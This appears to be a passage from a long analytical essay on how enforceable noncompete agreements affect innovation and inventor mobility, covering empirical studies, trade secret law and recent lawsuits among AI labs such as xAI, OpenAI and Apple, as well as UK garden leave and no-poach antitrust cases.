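A contract normally requires each side to give something, so when an employer asks a current employee to sign a noncompete, a court may have to decide whether letting the employee keep the job is enough. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) describes a 2002 Virginia case in which the judge decided that it wasn't, which made noncompetes there harder to enforce. Two years later the Ohio Supreme Court decided that it was, according to *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation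 Across Product Markets* (Mueller, 2022). Such rulings come from individual lawsuits but apply statewide, so their timing should have little to do with how inventive the state was about to become.

*Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) first compares Ohio with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that together resembled Ohio before the ruling. After the ruling, patenting in Ohio fell relative to the mix, and so did inventors' moves between employers within the state. Something else that happened in Ohio after 2004 could have caused these declines, so both teams also pooled changes in noncompete enforceability from many states.

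Johnson and colleagues rated every state in every year from 1991 to 2014 using the legal scholar Norman Bishara's scale. They scored seven aspects of each state's law from 0 to 10, including what the employer has to prove and whether a judge may rewrite a noncompete that is too broad. A weighted sum of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how easily employers can enforce noncompetes. There were 73 changes in enforceability over the period, about 90% of them from court decisions.

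The main estimate uses only the first change in each of 15 states. Johnson and colleagues compared those states with ten others and the District of Columbia, where the law never changed, from four years before each change to ten years after it. The average change was 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1, so most states were adjusting their law rather than banning noncompetes or allowing them for the first time.

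### Research spending rises but patents fall

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Johnson and colleagues found that when a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by an average amount, citation-weighted patents fell by 15.7% across the state and by 18.4% within a typical technology. Citation weighting gives more weight to patents that later patents cite often, so trivial patents add little to the total. Before the law changed, patenting had followed similar trends in the states that changed it and the states that didn't, and the gap between them grew over the next ten years.

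The size of the fall depends on the method. When Johnson and colleagues treated every change in law as equally large, they estimated a fall of 9.9%. In separate estimates for the fifteen states, tighter enforcement was associated with fewer patents in ten, almost no change in three, and more patents in two, one of which was Alaska, where inventors file few patents. The evidence is stronger for tightening than for loosening. Patents seemed to rise in states that had loosened their law, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

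The main estimate excludes California, Washington and Vermont because their patenting trends before the law changed were too unusual for any other state to be a fair comparison. Adding them back makes the estimated fall larger, so leaving them out did not create the result. But the main figure therefore excludes Silicon Valley and Seattle.

Patents can fall without a fall in inventions, because a firm whose employees can't easily leave may feel safe keeping an idea secret instead of patenting it. Kang and Lee (2022), whose work Johnson and colleagues discuss, found that California firms changed how they divided their ideas between patents and secrecy after noncompetes there became harder to enforce.

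Johnson and colleagues looked for signs that firms had switched from patenting to secrecy. Companies that make drugs and medical devices patent nearly everything they discover, because rivals can easily copy a finished product. Their patents still fell by about 18% when noncompetes became easier to enforce, although this estimate is less certain than the main one. Public companies were hardly more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports after such a change, with an estimated rise of 1.2%. That measure is blunt, since about 87% of the reports in the sample mentioned trade secrets anyway, and a firm that already mentions them can keep more ideas secret without changing its report.

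The quality of the lost patents is more convincing evidence that innovation fell. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, fell by 25.5%, while other patents fell by 10.2%. If firms had stopped patenting only minor ideas, breakthrough patents should have fallen less.

The hold-up problem did ease. Among publicly traded companies, an average tightening raised research spending relative to assets by 10.4%. Yet the same kind of tightening cut these companies' patents by 26.8%. By these estimates, a company that had been spending $100 million a year on research and getting 100 patents would spend about $110 million and get 73, so each patent would cost about 50% more. The figures for public companies come from a different method, which tends to give larger effects, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

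Other economists agree that noncompetes encourage investment but disagree about which kind. Johnson and colleagues found more research spending but no change in spending on buildings and equipment, while Jeffers found the reverse. Data centers are physical investment, so if Jeffers is right, an AI lab that fears losing its researchers might build fewer data centers. Still, Meta has greatly increased its capital spending even though its home state doesn't enforce noncompetes.

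The extra research money might also pay for bolder projects that fail more often. Conti (2014), using changes in enforcement in Texas and Florida, estimated that firms take on riskier research when noncompetes are easier to enforce. Such firms should produce fewer patents overall but a larger number of outstanding ones, which doesn't fit the large fall in breakthroughs across the fifteen states. Xiao (2022) found nearly the opposite of Conti's result among medical device makers, which did more work that built on existing knowledge and less that departed from it after noncompetes became easier to enforce.

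### Where the two teams disagree

Reinmuth and Rockall used a partly different record of law changes and found a similar fall in patents, about 14% within five years. Patents fell by 32% in young technological fields and by about 13% in older ones. At companies that had ever received venture capital, they fell by 23%.

They also found that the productivity of publicly traded companies fell by about 6% after five years, and that this decline started later than the fall in patents. This helps answer the worry about secrecy, because a company that had only stopped patenting its ideas would still be using them, so its productivity should not have fallen.

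| After an average-sized tightening | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Down 16 to 18%, weighted by citations, over ten years | Down about 14%, unweighted, within five years |
| Inventors' moves between employers | Down 3.5% | Down 31% |
| New firms | About 3% fewer new workplaces in high-tech industries | Little change |

The two teams agree about patents, but their estimates of how much less inventors moved differ widely. Part of the difficulty is that patent records miss anyone who doesn't patent again after moving. Tighter noncompetes reduce patenting, so recorded moves would fall even if people changed jobs as often as before.

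To correct for this, Johnson and colleagues simulated inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate of 8% a year. After a tightening, these inventors seemed to move less often, but only because fewer patents recorded their moves. Subtracting this false decline from the raw estimate removed about two thirds of the apparent fall. Government records of job changes in high-tech industries, which don't depend on patents, show a similar fall of 3.7%.

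The correction can't explain most of the disagreement, because even the uncorrected estimate implies a fall of only about 11%. Reinmuth and Rockall's figure also rose from 22% in their 2024 draft to 31% in their latest results. It seems safe to say that tighter noncompetes reduce inventors' moves, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

New firms are the other point of disagreement. Johnson and colleagues found about 3% fewer new workplaces in high-tech industries, and about 7% less job creation at new workplaces. Patents by startups fell by 22.4%, compared with 8.6% at other organizations. Reinmuth and Rockall found no significant change in applications to start businesses. They estimated a small negative effect on patents by newly founded companies, so they concluded that a lack of new firms could not explain the overall fall in innovation.

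These results may be compatible, because the teams counted different things. Many people who apply to start a business never hire anyone, and most businesses are not in technology. Noncompetes could therefore prevent a promising startup from recruiting the engineers it needs to grow without changing the number of applications. The count of new workplaces is also imperfect, because it can include new branches of existing companies.

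In 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers only. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *State legislatures targeting noncompete clauses* reports that a study by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, found that the number of technology startups rose by 10.2%. The effect on startups matters for AI because researchers who leave labs often start companies, as Mira Murati did with Thinking Machines and Jeff Dean did with Discovery Loop.

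### Do patents fall because know-how stops spreading?

For the diffusion view to hold, patents must fall because less know-how passes between firms. Both teams looked for evidence of this in patent citations. Johnson and colleagues compared patents that cited at least one other American company with patents that cited none. The first group draws on other companies' work, so it should fall more if know-how stops spreading. It fell by 11.7%, while the second group fell by 5.8%.

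That fits the diffusion view, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29). Over the first five years alone, the gap was wider, 11.6% against 2.5%, and less likely to arise by chance (p = 0.07). Similarly, Reinmuth and Rockall found that companies cited their own patents more and other companies' patents less after noncompetes became easier to enforce.

Johnson and colleagues also compared 19 technologies and found that patents fell most where inventors' moves fell most, in a nearly one-for-one relationship. They treated this as suggestive, because something else could have reduced both.

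A one-for-one relationship also leaves much of the fall in patents unexplained. The 3.5% fall in moves that they estimated would then go with a fall in patents of only about 3%, rather than 16 to 18%. The rest would have to come from something that doesn't depend on the number of moves, such as weaker effort or struggling startups. If Reinmuth and Rockall's estimate of 31% is closer to the truth, reduced mobility could account for the whole fall. The disagreement about moves therefore matters for the diffusion view, even though the two teams agree about patents.

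### Worse matches when inventors can't join a competitor

Patents could also fall because noncompetes push inventors into jobs where they are less productive, even if no know-how would have spread otherwise. Mueller followed about 600,000 inventors at American companies and found that they became about 25% more likely to change industries after their state tightened enforcement. Technical workers in Michigan had also become more likely to change industries after that state's reform.

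The new jobs suited the inventors less well. The overlap between an inventor's technical field and the new employer's shrank by 20%. When inventors switched industries after a tightening, their later patents scored 10 to 20% lower on citations or financial value. Inventors who joined close competitors had longer gaps between jobs, possibly because they waited for their noncompetes to expire.

Two details suggest that noncompetes caused inventors to switch industries. Switching rose only among inventors whose employers mentioned noncompetes in their financial filings, and the rise began after the law changed and built up gradually. But Mueller found no opposite effect when states loosened enforcement. We would expect one if inventors had been stuck in the wrong industry and could now return, though some may have lost touch with their old field by then.

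An AI researcher who left a lab under a strict noncompete might have to spend a year on something else, such as drug discovery software. The field would lose that year of work on frontier models even if the researcher had no secrets to pass on, so people who disagree about diffusion can agree that this is a drawback of noncompetes.

He and Wintoki (2026), in *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance*, studied the opposite change, when states made noncompetes harder to enforce. Using data on public companies from 1992 to 2014, they compared firms that rely heavily on knowledge workers, such as engineers and scientists, with other firms in the same state. Profits as a share of assets rose by 1.4 percentage points at the firms that rely on knowledge workers, relative to the others.

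He and Wintoki considered two explanations. Workers who can leave more easily have more reason to improve their skills, which should help firms of every quality. Or the best workers may move to the best firms, which should mainly help the top firms. The gains went mostly to firms that were already the most productive, and more productive inventors also moved toward more productive firms.

As a result, the gap between strong and weak firms grew, whereas under the diffusion view it should have narrowed. Free movement may widen the gap when the best people all prefer the same few employers. Something similar may be happening in AI, where Anthropic has been hiring far more researchers than it loses.

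It is less clear that this sorting raises total output. He and Wintoki compared firms with one another, so a strong firm's gain could partly be a weak firm's loss. They acknowledge that the overall benefit depends on how one weighs gains at the top against losses lower down. The better-match argument holds only if the gains outweigh the losses, and profits can't show whether they do.

### Does innovation just move to another state?

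A state that makes noncompetes easier to enforce might lose inventors who then patent the same ideas in other states. Its own patents would fall, but the country's total would not. Johnson and colleagues designed a test for this state-level version of the reallocation view.

They then compared technologies instead of states, counting each technology's patents nationwide. Inventors in different fields cluster in different states, so a change in one state's rules affects some technologies more than others. Suppose one technology gets half its patents from a state that raises its enforceability score by 0.08, and the rest from states that change nothing. The technology's exposure to tighter noncompetes is half of 0.08, or 0.04. Another technology, with a tenth of its patents in that state, has an exposure of 0.008. If tighter noncompetes only drive inventors across state lines, patents in both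 technologies should grow equally fast nationwide.

Stricter enforcement reduced innovation nationwide rather than simply moving inventors to other states. Patents grew more slowly in the technologies more exposed to it. Johnson and colleagues calculated that if every state tightened by the average amount, citation-weighted patents in a typical technology would fall by 23% nationwide, compared with their state-level estimate of 18.4%. If inventors had simply moved, the national fall should have been close to zero. Liyan Shi, an economist who discussed an earlier version of the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, accepted the conclusion in *Discussion of Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), calling it a "true loss in innovation, not reallocation to other states."

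Johnson and colleagues think the national figure is larger because when inventors in one state produce fewer ideas, inventors in other states have less to build on. They found some support for this inside companies. When noncompetes became easier to enforce in one state, citation-weighted patents also fell by 2.6% in other states where the same companies had inventors.

The evidence for this extra harm is weaker than the evidence against displacement. In their detailed results, Johnson and colleagues estimate a national fall of 25%, and other versions of the calculation give about 20% to 32%. Every version's margin of error includes the state estimate of 18.4%, so the national effect may be no larger than the state one. Reinmuth and Rockall found little sign of effects across state lines in either direction, and no meaningful rise in inventors moving between states. The Michigan study did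 find more emigration, though few people moved.

The test also assumes that the exposed technologies would otherwise have grown about as fast as the rest, and California makes this doubtful. Its law changed little while its computer industry boomed, so technologies concentrated there would show low exposure and fast growth even if noncompetes had no effect. Johnson and colleagues compared technologies within the same broad field, which should reduce this problem, but a broad field can contain both computing and much slower-growing technologies.

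This is still the closest available test of the reallocation view, because it measures a technology's total output regardless of which company or state produces it. If job moves only changed which companies employed the best people, making moves harder should have left the total about the same. The fall in breakthrough patents also suggests that the loss was more than followers catching up more slowly, although Johnson and colleagues measured breakthroughs only within states.

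This evidence isn't a test of AI labs, partly because noncompetes do more than limit poaching. Stricter enforcement may also reduce effort, discourage startups and push people into other industries, so a fall in total patents doesn't isolate the effect of less poaching. The reallocation view also depends on labs being short of chips and skilled labor, which these data don't measure. Most inventors in the 1990s and 2000s probably faced no comparable shortage, so more ideas could lead directly to more patents.

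### How far do these results apply to AI labs?

Frontier labs protect most of what they know about training by keeping it secret, so patents would miss much of any change in their progress. Secrecy could also strengthen both effects of noncompetes. A lab that can't read about a rival's methods in patents may be able to learn them only by hiring its researchers, so restricting moves would block more know-how. But poaching should also do more to discourage research at a lab than at a chip company with patents. The chip company could still sue the new employer for using its invention, while a lab may find it hard to prove that a rival is using its leaked secret. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

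Reinmuth and Rockall's result for young fields is the best reason to expect large benefits from mobility in AI. A young field has more open questions and fewer published answers, so knowing what failed at another company saves more work. But the young fields in their study included much of modern software and information technology, where a small team can often test an idea cheaply, while testing one at the frontier of AI may take thousands of chips.

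The hold-up problem may also work differently for researchers whom every lab wants. Gopal, Li and Rawling (2026) describe a model in *Noncompete Agreements and Bargaining Power* in which noncompetes encourage firms to invest in workers' industry-specific skills when firms have all the power in setting pay. When workers have enough bargaining power, firms don't invest in these skills with or without a noncompete. If that is right, noncompetes would do little to make labs train their most sought-after researchers. This reasoning doesn't extend to a lab's spending on experiments, which leads to better models even if the lab teaches its staff nothing.

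The timescales also differ, as the fall in patents built up over ten years, whereas frontier labs release new models every few months. A lab may get most of the advantage from a method before a rival can use it, which would weaken the hold-up problem. The benefits of mobility could also come faster in AI, but patent studies cannot show that they do.

The records of law changes are also old. Johnson and colleagues' records end in 2014 and Reinmuth and Rockall's main sample ends in 2016, both before the Transformer existed. More recent changes will provide some new evidence. In July 2023, Minnesota joined California, North Dakota and Oklahoma in refusing to enforce noncompetes, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Patents take an average of about two years to go from application to grant, so any effect on patents granted in Minnesota is only beginning to appear. Sam Peak, writing for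 the same organization, describes many of the reforms that states passed in 2026 as limited. Nebraska's, for example, covers healthcare staffing agencies, so it won't provide evidence about engineers.

Most of the changes economists have studied were also small, and the effect of a small change may depend on where a state starts. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to the levels of enforcement that American states have had, and accept that at some levels the gain in training or risky research could outweigh the loss of mobility. The 15 states in Johnson and colleagues' main estimate mostly allowed noncompetes both before and after the law changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, which voids noncompetes, so the studies can't provide a precise estimate of how much AI progress would slow if these companies' researchers could no longer move freely.

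## What may a departing AI researcher legally take to a rival?

California doesn't enforce noncompetes, so a researcher who quits a lab there can join a rival immediately, though trade secret law limits what information they may use in the new job. A researcher who quits Google DeepMind in London may have to wait up to a year before joining a rival, which keeps all their knowledge and skills from the new employer during that time, not just trade secrets.

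### General skill and trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws protect information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. To win a case, the owner must also show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used the information. A rival that finds the same method through its own experiments does not violate these laws.

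Employees may take their general knowledge, skill and experience anywhere, even if they gained it at the old employer's expense. Without that rule, engineers would become harder for other companies to hire with every year they worked. For example, an engineer who has learned to track down faults in a training run on thousands of chips may use that skill at a rival, but the program the old lab wrote to detect such faults belongs to that lab.

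A lot of know-how falls between those two examples. Suppose a researcher's lab spends $10 million discovering that a training method fails above a certain model size. A general suspicion of methods that have worked only on small models is skill, but the exact size at which this method failed could be a trade secret. The researcher may not be able to separate the two, because the suspicion came partly from that experiment.

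Most courts treat a memorized trade secret like a copied one, so remembering a result rather than copying it doesn't make it lawful to use. Knowledge of failed experiments can also be a trade secret, since the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that protection can extend to research showing that a process will not work. Such knowledge is one of the hardest trade secrets to defend in court, because the old lab would have to prove that its rival skipped an experiment on the recruit's advice.

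Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, lists proprietary training data, new architecture choices and unpublished source code as things the law can protect. A lab can't claim trade secret protection for what the field already knows, even if the lab never discusses it in public.

### Would a researcher inevitably use the old lab's secrets?

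In 1994 William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's prices and marketing plans for the coming year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and PepsiCo had no proof that he had taken documents. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court still upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. The judges thought he couldn't make decisions at Quaker without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. They also doubted his honesty, because he had misled PepsiCo about the offer.

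Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court may bar someone from a job in which they would inevitably use a former employer's trade secrets. The doctrine could apply to almost any senior AI researcher. Someone who has led pretraining at one lab can hardly plan a training run at another without drawing on what the first lab learned. A judge who accepted the doctrine could in effect impose a noncompete on a person who never agreed to one.

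California's courts rejected the doctrine for that reason in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who had joined a competing lock maker. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), as Beck Reed Riden explains, a California court added that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. Under the federal act, judges also may not bar people from a job merely because of what they know, and any conditions they set must rest on evidence that someone threatens to misuse a secret.

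### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was an engineer on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and accepted an offer from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI sued him that August for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, fraud and violating California's computer access law. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he uploaded xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account. It also alleges that he confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Li has denied wrongdoing.

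On September 2, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not take any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. OpenAI then withdrew its offer.

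The order worked like a short noncompete, even though the state doesn't enforce noncompetes. But Lin based it on evidence about files, and Li could become free to work again by getting rid of them. He still could not use or disclose xAI's confidential information, though nobody could require him to forget it. It would have been much harder to keep a researcher out of a job if he had left with no files.

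Li also faced a possible criminal case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports his lawyer's concern that complying with the civil order might force Li to incriminate himself. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, so a researcher who copies files risks prosecution as well as losing a job.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of organizing the departures of eight engineers and executives that summer to get xAI's secrets. The claims about the eight differed widely, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Besides Li, xAI accused another engineer of copying files to his own device, including a recording of a meeting about Musk's plans. It said two people had kept work chats on their personal devices, and another had tried and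 failed to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI. Two others had left, but xAI didn't accuse them of taking anything.

Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026. At that stage a judge decides only whether the company's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. xAI had described what its employees did before they left but almost nothing that OpenAI did. Two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they allegedly took files, but Lin did not think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged them. xAI also had not alleged facts showing that any of the employees used its secrets at OpenAI. Lin had warned earlier, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*, that xAI's argument came within "a hair's breadth" of punishing mere possession.

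xAI's success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the restraining order kept him from starting work, he could not have used any xAI code there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The revised complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which labs use to train reasoning models on practice problems, and wanted the secrets of Grok 4.

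On June 15 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI try again. She held that asking candidates about earlier work is routine and doesn't show that a company wanted them to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could face a lawsuit "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). She also found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets.

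This ruling protects job interviews as a way for know-how to spread, even when nobody changes jobs. A lab that interviews ten people from a rival and hires one has heard ten accounts of how the rival works. But candidates still have to keep the rival's secrets, and the lab can be liable if an interviewer deliberately asks for one. In practice, candidates can probably describe a problem they solved in enough detail to be useful without revealing the exact method.

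On July 13 xAI gave notice that it was appealing the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its employees from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Even an unsuccessful suit can discourage employees from leaving, since few engineers want to be named in a complaint.

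### Could a lab prove that a rival's model contains its secret?

If its case had continued, xAI would have had to show that a stolen file or method had influenced OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compares this with older software cases, in which the evidence was visible from outside. Autodesk, which makes design software, could show that a competitor's product had the same bugs as its own.

The speed of a rival's progress can also be evidence that it used stolen trade secrets. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused a former executive of taking its code to a startup. The startup demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee had left WeRide to join it, and an expert said nobody could have developed them independently so fast. The startup's cars also had their radar in the same unusual place as WeRide's. The judge found this evidence convincing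 enough to grant an injunction before trial.

A rival's fast progress is weaker evidence that it used a secret when the product is a language model, because labs release better ones every few months. Meta's models improved quickly after it hired researchers from OpenAI and Google, but its new chips could also explain the improvement, so the speed doesn't show that anyone used a secret. Outsiders also can't inspect how a model was trained, and a method that halves the compute for a training run may leave no trace in the finished model.

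The best evidence would be in the rival's internal records. A company normally gets access to those only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, but it may need them to write a complaint that survives, so labs with a real grievance will sometimes lose. Allowing access earlier would let a lab search a competitor's most valuable files whenever a few employees moved there.

### Apple and OpenAI sue each other

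Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than model training, but Apple alleges the kind of conduct that was missing from xAI's case. Apple claims that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions at their interviews. It also accuses an engineer, Chang Liu, of keeping his Apple laptop and using it to download confidential documents after he left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations.

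Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Hiring them does not by itself show that OpenAI took secrets, just as eight departures did not show it in xAI's case. The alleged instruction to bring prototypes is far more important because, if true, it would connect OpenAI's management to the taking of secrets. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports.

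By mid-October, OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Neither the agreement nor the judge's statement settles whether OpenAI stole anything.

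OpenAI countersued on November 27. It alleges that Apple rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and brought back information about an unreleased device and later hardware plans. It also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with OpenAI and of monitoring the personal devices and accounts of people who leave. Apple denies using the man to obtain OpenAI's secrets and calls the counterclaims a distraction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

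Hardware companies may find such cases easier to pursue because a prototype is a physical object and a finished device can be inspected. A win for Apple would probably make AI labs more careful about what they ask candidates to bring, but it would do little to help a lab prove that a recruit had described a training method from memory.

### A year out of the field in Britain

Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. The lab has reportedly used noncompetes to keep some departing staff, especially those on Gemini, from joining rivals for six months. Some senior researchers face a year of garden leave, during which the company pays them but they may not work for it or anyone else. A year is "forever in AI," according to a former employee quoted in TechRepublic's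 *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who moved to Microsoft, wrote in March 2025 that DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how to escape their contracts. He had an interest in the matter because Microsoft, a competitor, wanted to hire such people. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. No public figures show how many researchers have waited out a year-long noncompete.

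How much a lab gains from the delay depends on how quickly a rival would make the same discovery on its own. Suppose DeepMind has a method that a rival would discover independently in eight months. A researcher who joins the rival immediately can give it the method eight months early. If the researcher first spends six months on leave, the rival can get the method only two months early, and after a year of leave it gains no time at all.

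Product plans and early knowledge of unreleased models probably lose most of their value within six months. Buck's guess of 2.5 months for the value of inside information is consistent with this, although he was thinking mainly of safety work. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 between April and October 2026, so a researcher who left in April and waited six months would have known mainly about models that OpenAI had since replaced. Training settings for those models would also have been out of date. Some results may stay valuable for longer, such as a method that nobody outside the lab has thought to try.

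Judgment about experiments should outlast any of these, but a researcher on garden leave has no cluster to practice on and misses a year of results. The old lab also pays the researcher for a year without getting any work. If ten researchers each spend six months at home, the field loses five years of skilled labor. Under the reallocation view, this lost work slows progress in a way that letting people change labs would not.

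TechRepublic reports that some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California first to avoid the wait, but an English court might still enforce a contract signed in London.

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months but did not pass a law. In November 2025 the Labour government began a consultation, which ran until February 2026, on several options, including limiting the length of noncompetes and banning them outright. Either reform would help researchers less if it left garden leave alone, as the 2023 plan would have done, because labs could write longer notice periods into contracts and pay people to stay at home during them.

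### The federal ban that never took effect

The United States came close to applying California's approach nationwide. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted to ban almost all noncompetes. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the commission had no power to issue it. The commission appealed, but in September 2025 it dropped the appeal and said it would challenge particular employers' noncompetes instead.

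The ban would have changed little for researchers at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but more for those at labs in other states, where noncompetes still depend on state law.

Chinese law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know an employer's secrets, if the employer pays them during that time. Some restrictions reportedly go beyond contracts. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports to limit foreign travel. Such a limit would not stop a move to another Chinese lab, but it could prevent the informal conversations at foreign conferences through which know-how also spreads.

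### Why can't labs agree to leave each other's staff alone?

It would be illegal in the US for labs to agree not to recruit each other's staff, though such a pact would let them avoid bidding wars without asking employees to sign anything. Antitrust law treats employers as competitors for workers, so the pact would be similar to an agreement between shops not to compete for customers.

Between about 2005 and 2009, six pairs of Silicon Valley companies, including Apple and Google, and Google and Intel, allegedly promised not to make unsolicited approaches to each other's employees. Managers kept lists of companies whose employees recruiters should not call. The promises covered every kind of job, had no end date and did not depend on any joint project. Cold calls matter in this industry because many of the best engineers aren't looking for a new job, and an unexpected offer may be the only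 way they learn what a competitor would pay.

The US Justice Department sued six of the companies in September 2010 and settled with them the same day. The companies agreed to make no such pacts for five years, but paid their workers nothing. A former Lucasfilm engineer then brought a lawsuit that grew to cover about 64,000 employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million in 2014, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected it as too low. She approved $415 million in 2015, which brought the total from all the companies to $435 million, or about $6,800 per worker before legal fees. The economist Matthew Gibson later estimated that the agreements had reduced salaries at the companies by 5.6%.

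Since 2016 the Justice Department has warned that it may prosecute no-poach agreements as crimes. A narrow exception covers restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. Two labs building a data center together might agree not to recruit each other's engineers from that project while it lasts, but they could not extend the promise to all their researchers. A lab may also decide on its own not to hire from a rival, as long as it doesn't do so in exchange for the rival's promise to do the same.

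Without noncompetes or no-poach pacts, labs in California have to rely on pay, working conditions and trade secret lawsuits. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to these lawsuits because other laws protect their technology poorly.

### Which know-how can a researcher take?

For a researcher moving between labs in California, the rules work out roughly as follows.

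| Know-how | May the researcher use it at the new lab? | How easily can the old lab stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and skill at finding faults | Yes | It can't, except by persuading the person to stay |
| Methods that the field already knows | Yes | It can't |
| Unpublished results, including failures | Often not, if the lab kept them secret | With difficulty, because a conversation leaves little evidence |
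| Exact data mixtures and training settings | Usually not | With difficulty, unless the researcher copied them |
| Code, datasets and saved models | No | Fairly easily, because copying usually leaves records |

The law is more effective against the theft of files than against a researcher who remembers a result and mentions it to a new colleague, which is where it is least effective, even though the result may legally belong to the old lab. A careful lab can reduce such disclosures by telling recruits not to discuss their former employer's secrets, but it can't keep recruits from skipping an experiment they know will fail.

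Under British garden leave, a departing researcher must wait months before taking anything in the table to a rival, including the general skill in the first row, which no lab can claim to own. Garden leave is therefore a much stronger barrier to the spread of know-how than trade secret law, but it also keeps researchers from doing work that would have revealed no secrets.

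## How did earlier AI breakthroughs reach other labs?

Four well-known cases suggest that job moves often mattered less than other channels in spreading major AI advances, even though the law does little to stop researchers from using remembered results at a rival lab. Job moves were clearly decisive when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. With reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, rivals seem to have relied mainly on announcements, papers and their own experiments. There is too little evidence to tell how much job moves helped spread the Chinchilla scaling laws.

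### How OpenAI staff took large-scale training to Anthropic

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It closely resembled earlier models, and its main advance was its size, 175 billion parameters. That January, OpenAI had published scaling laws, equations describing how a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. A lab could use them to forecast how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it.

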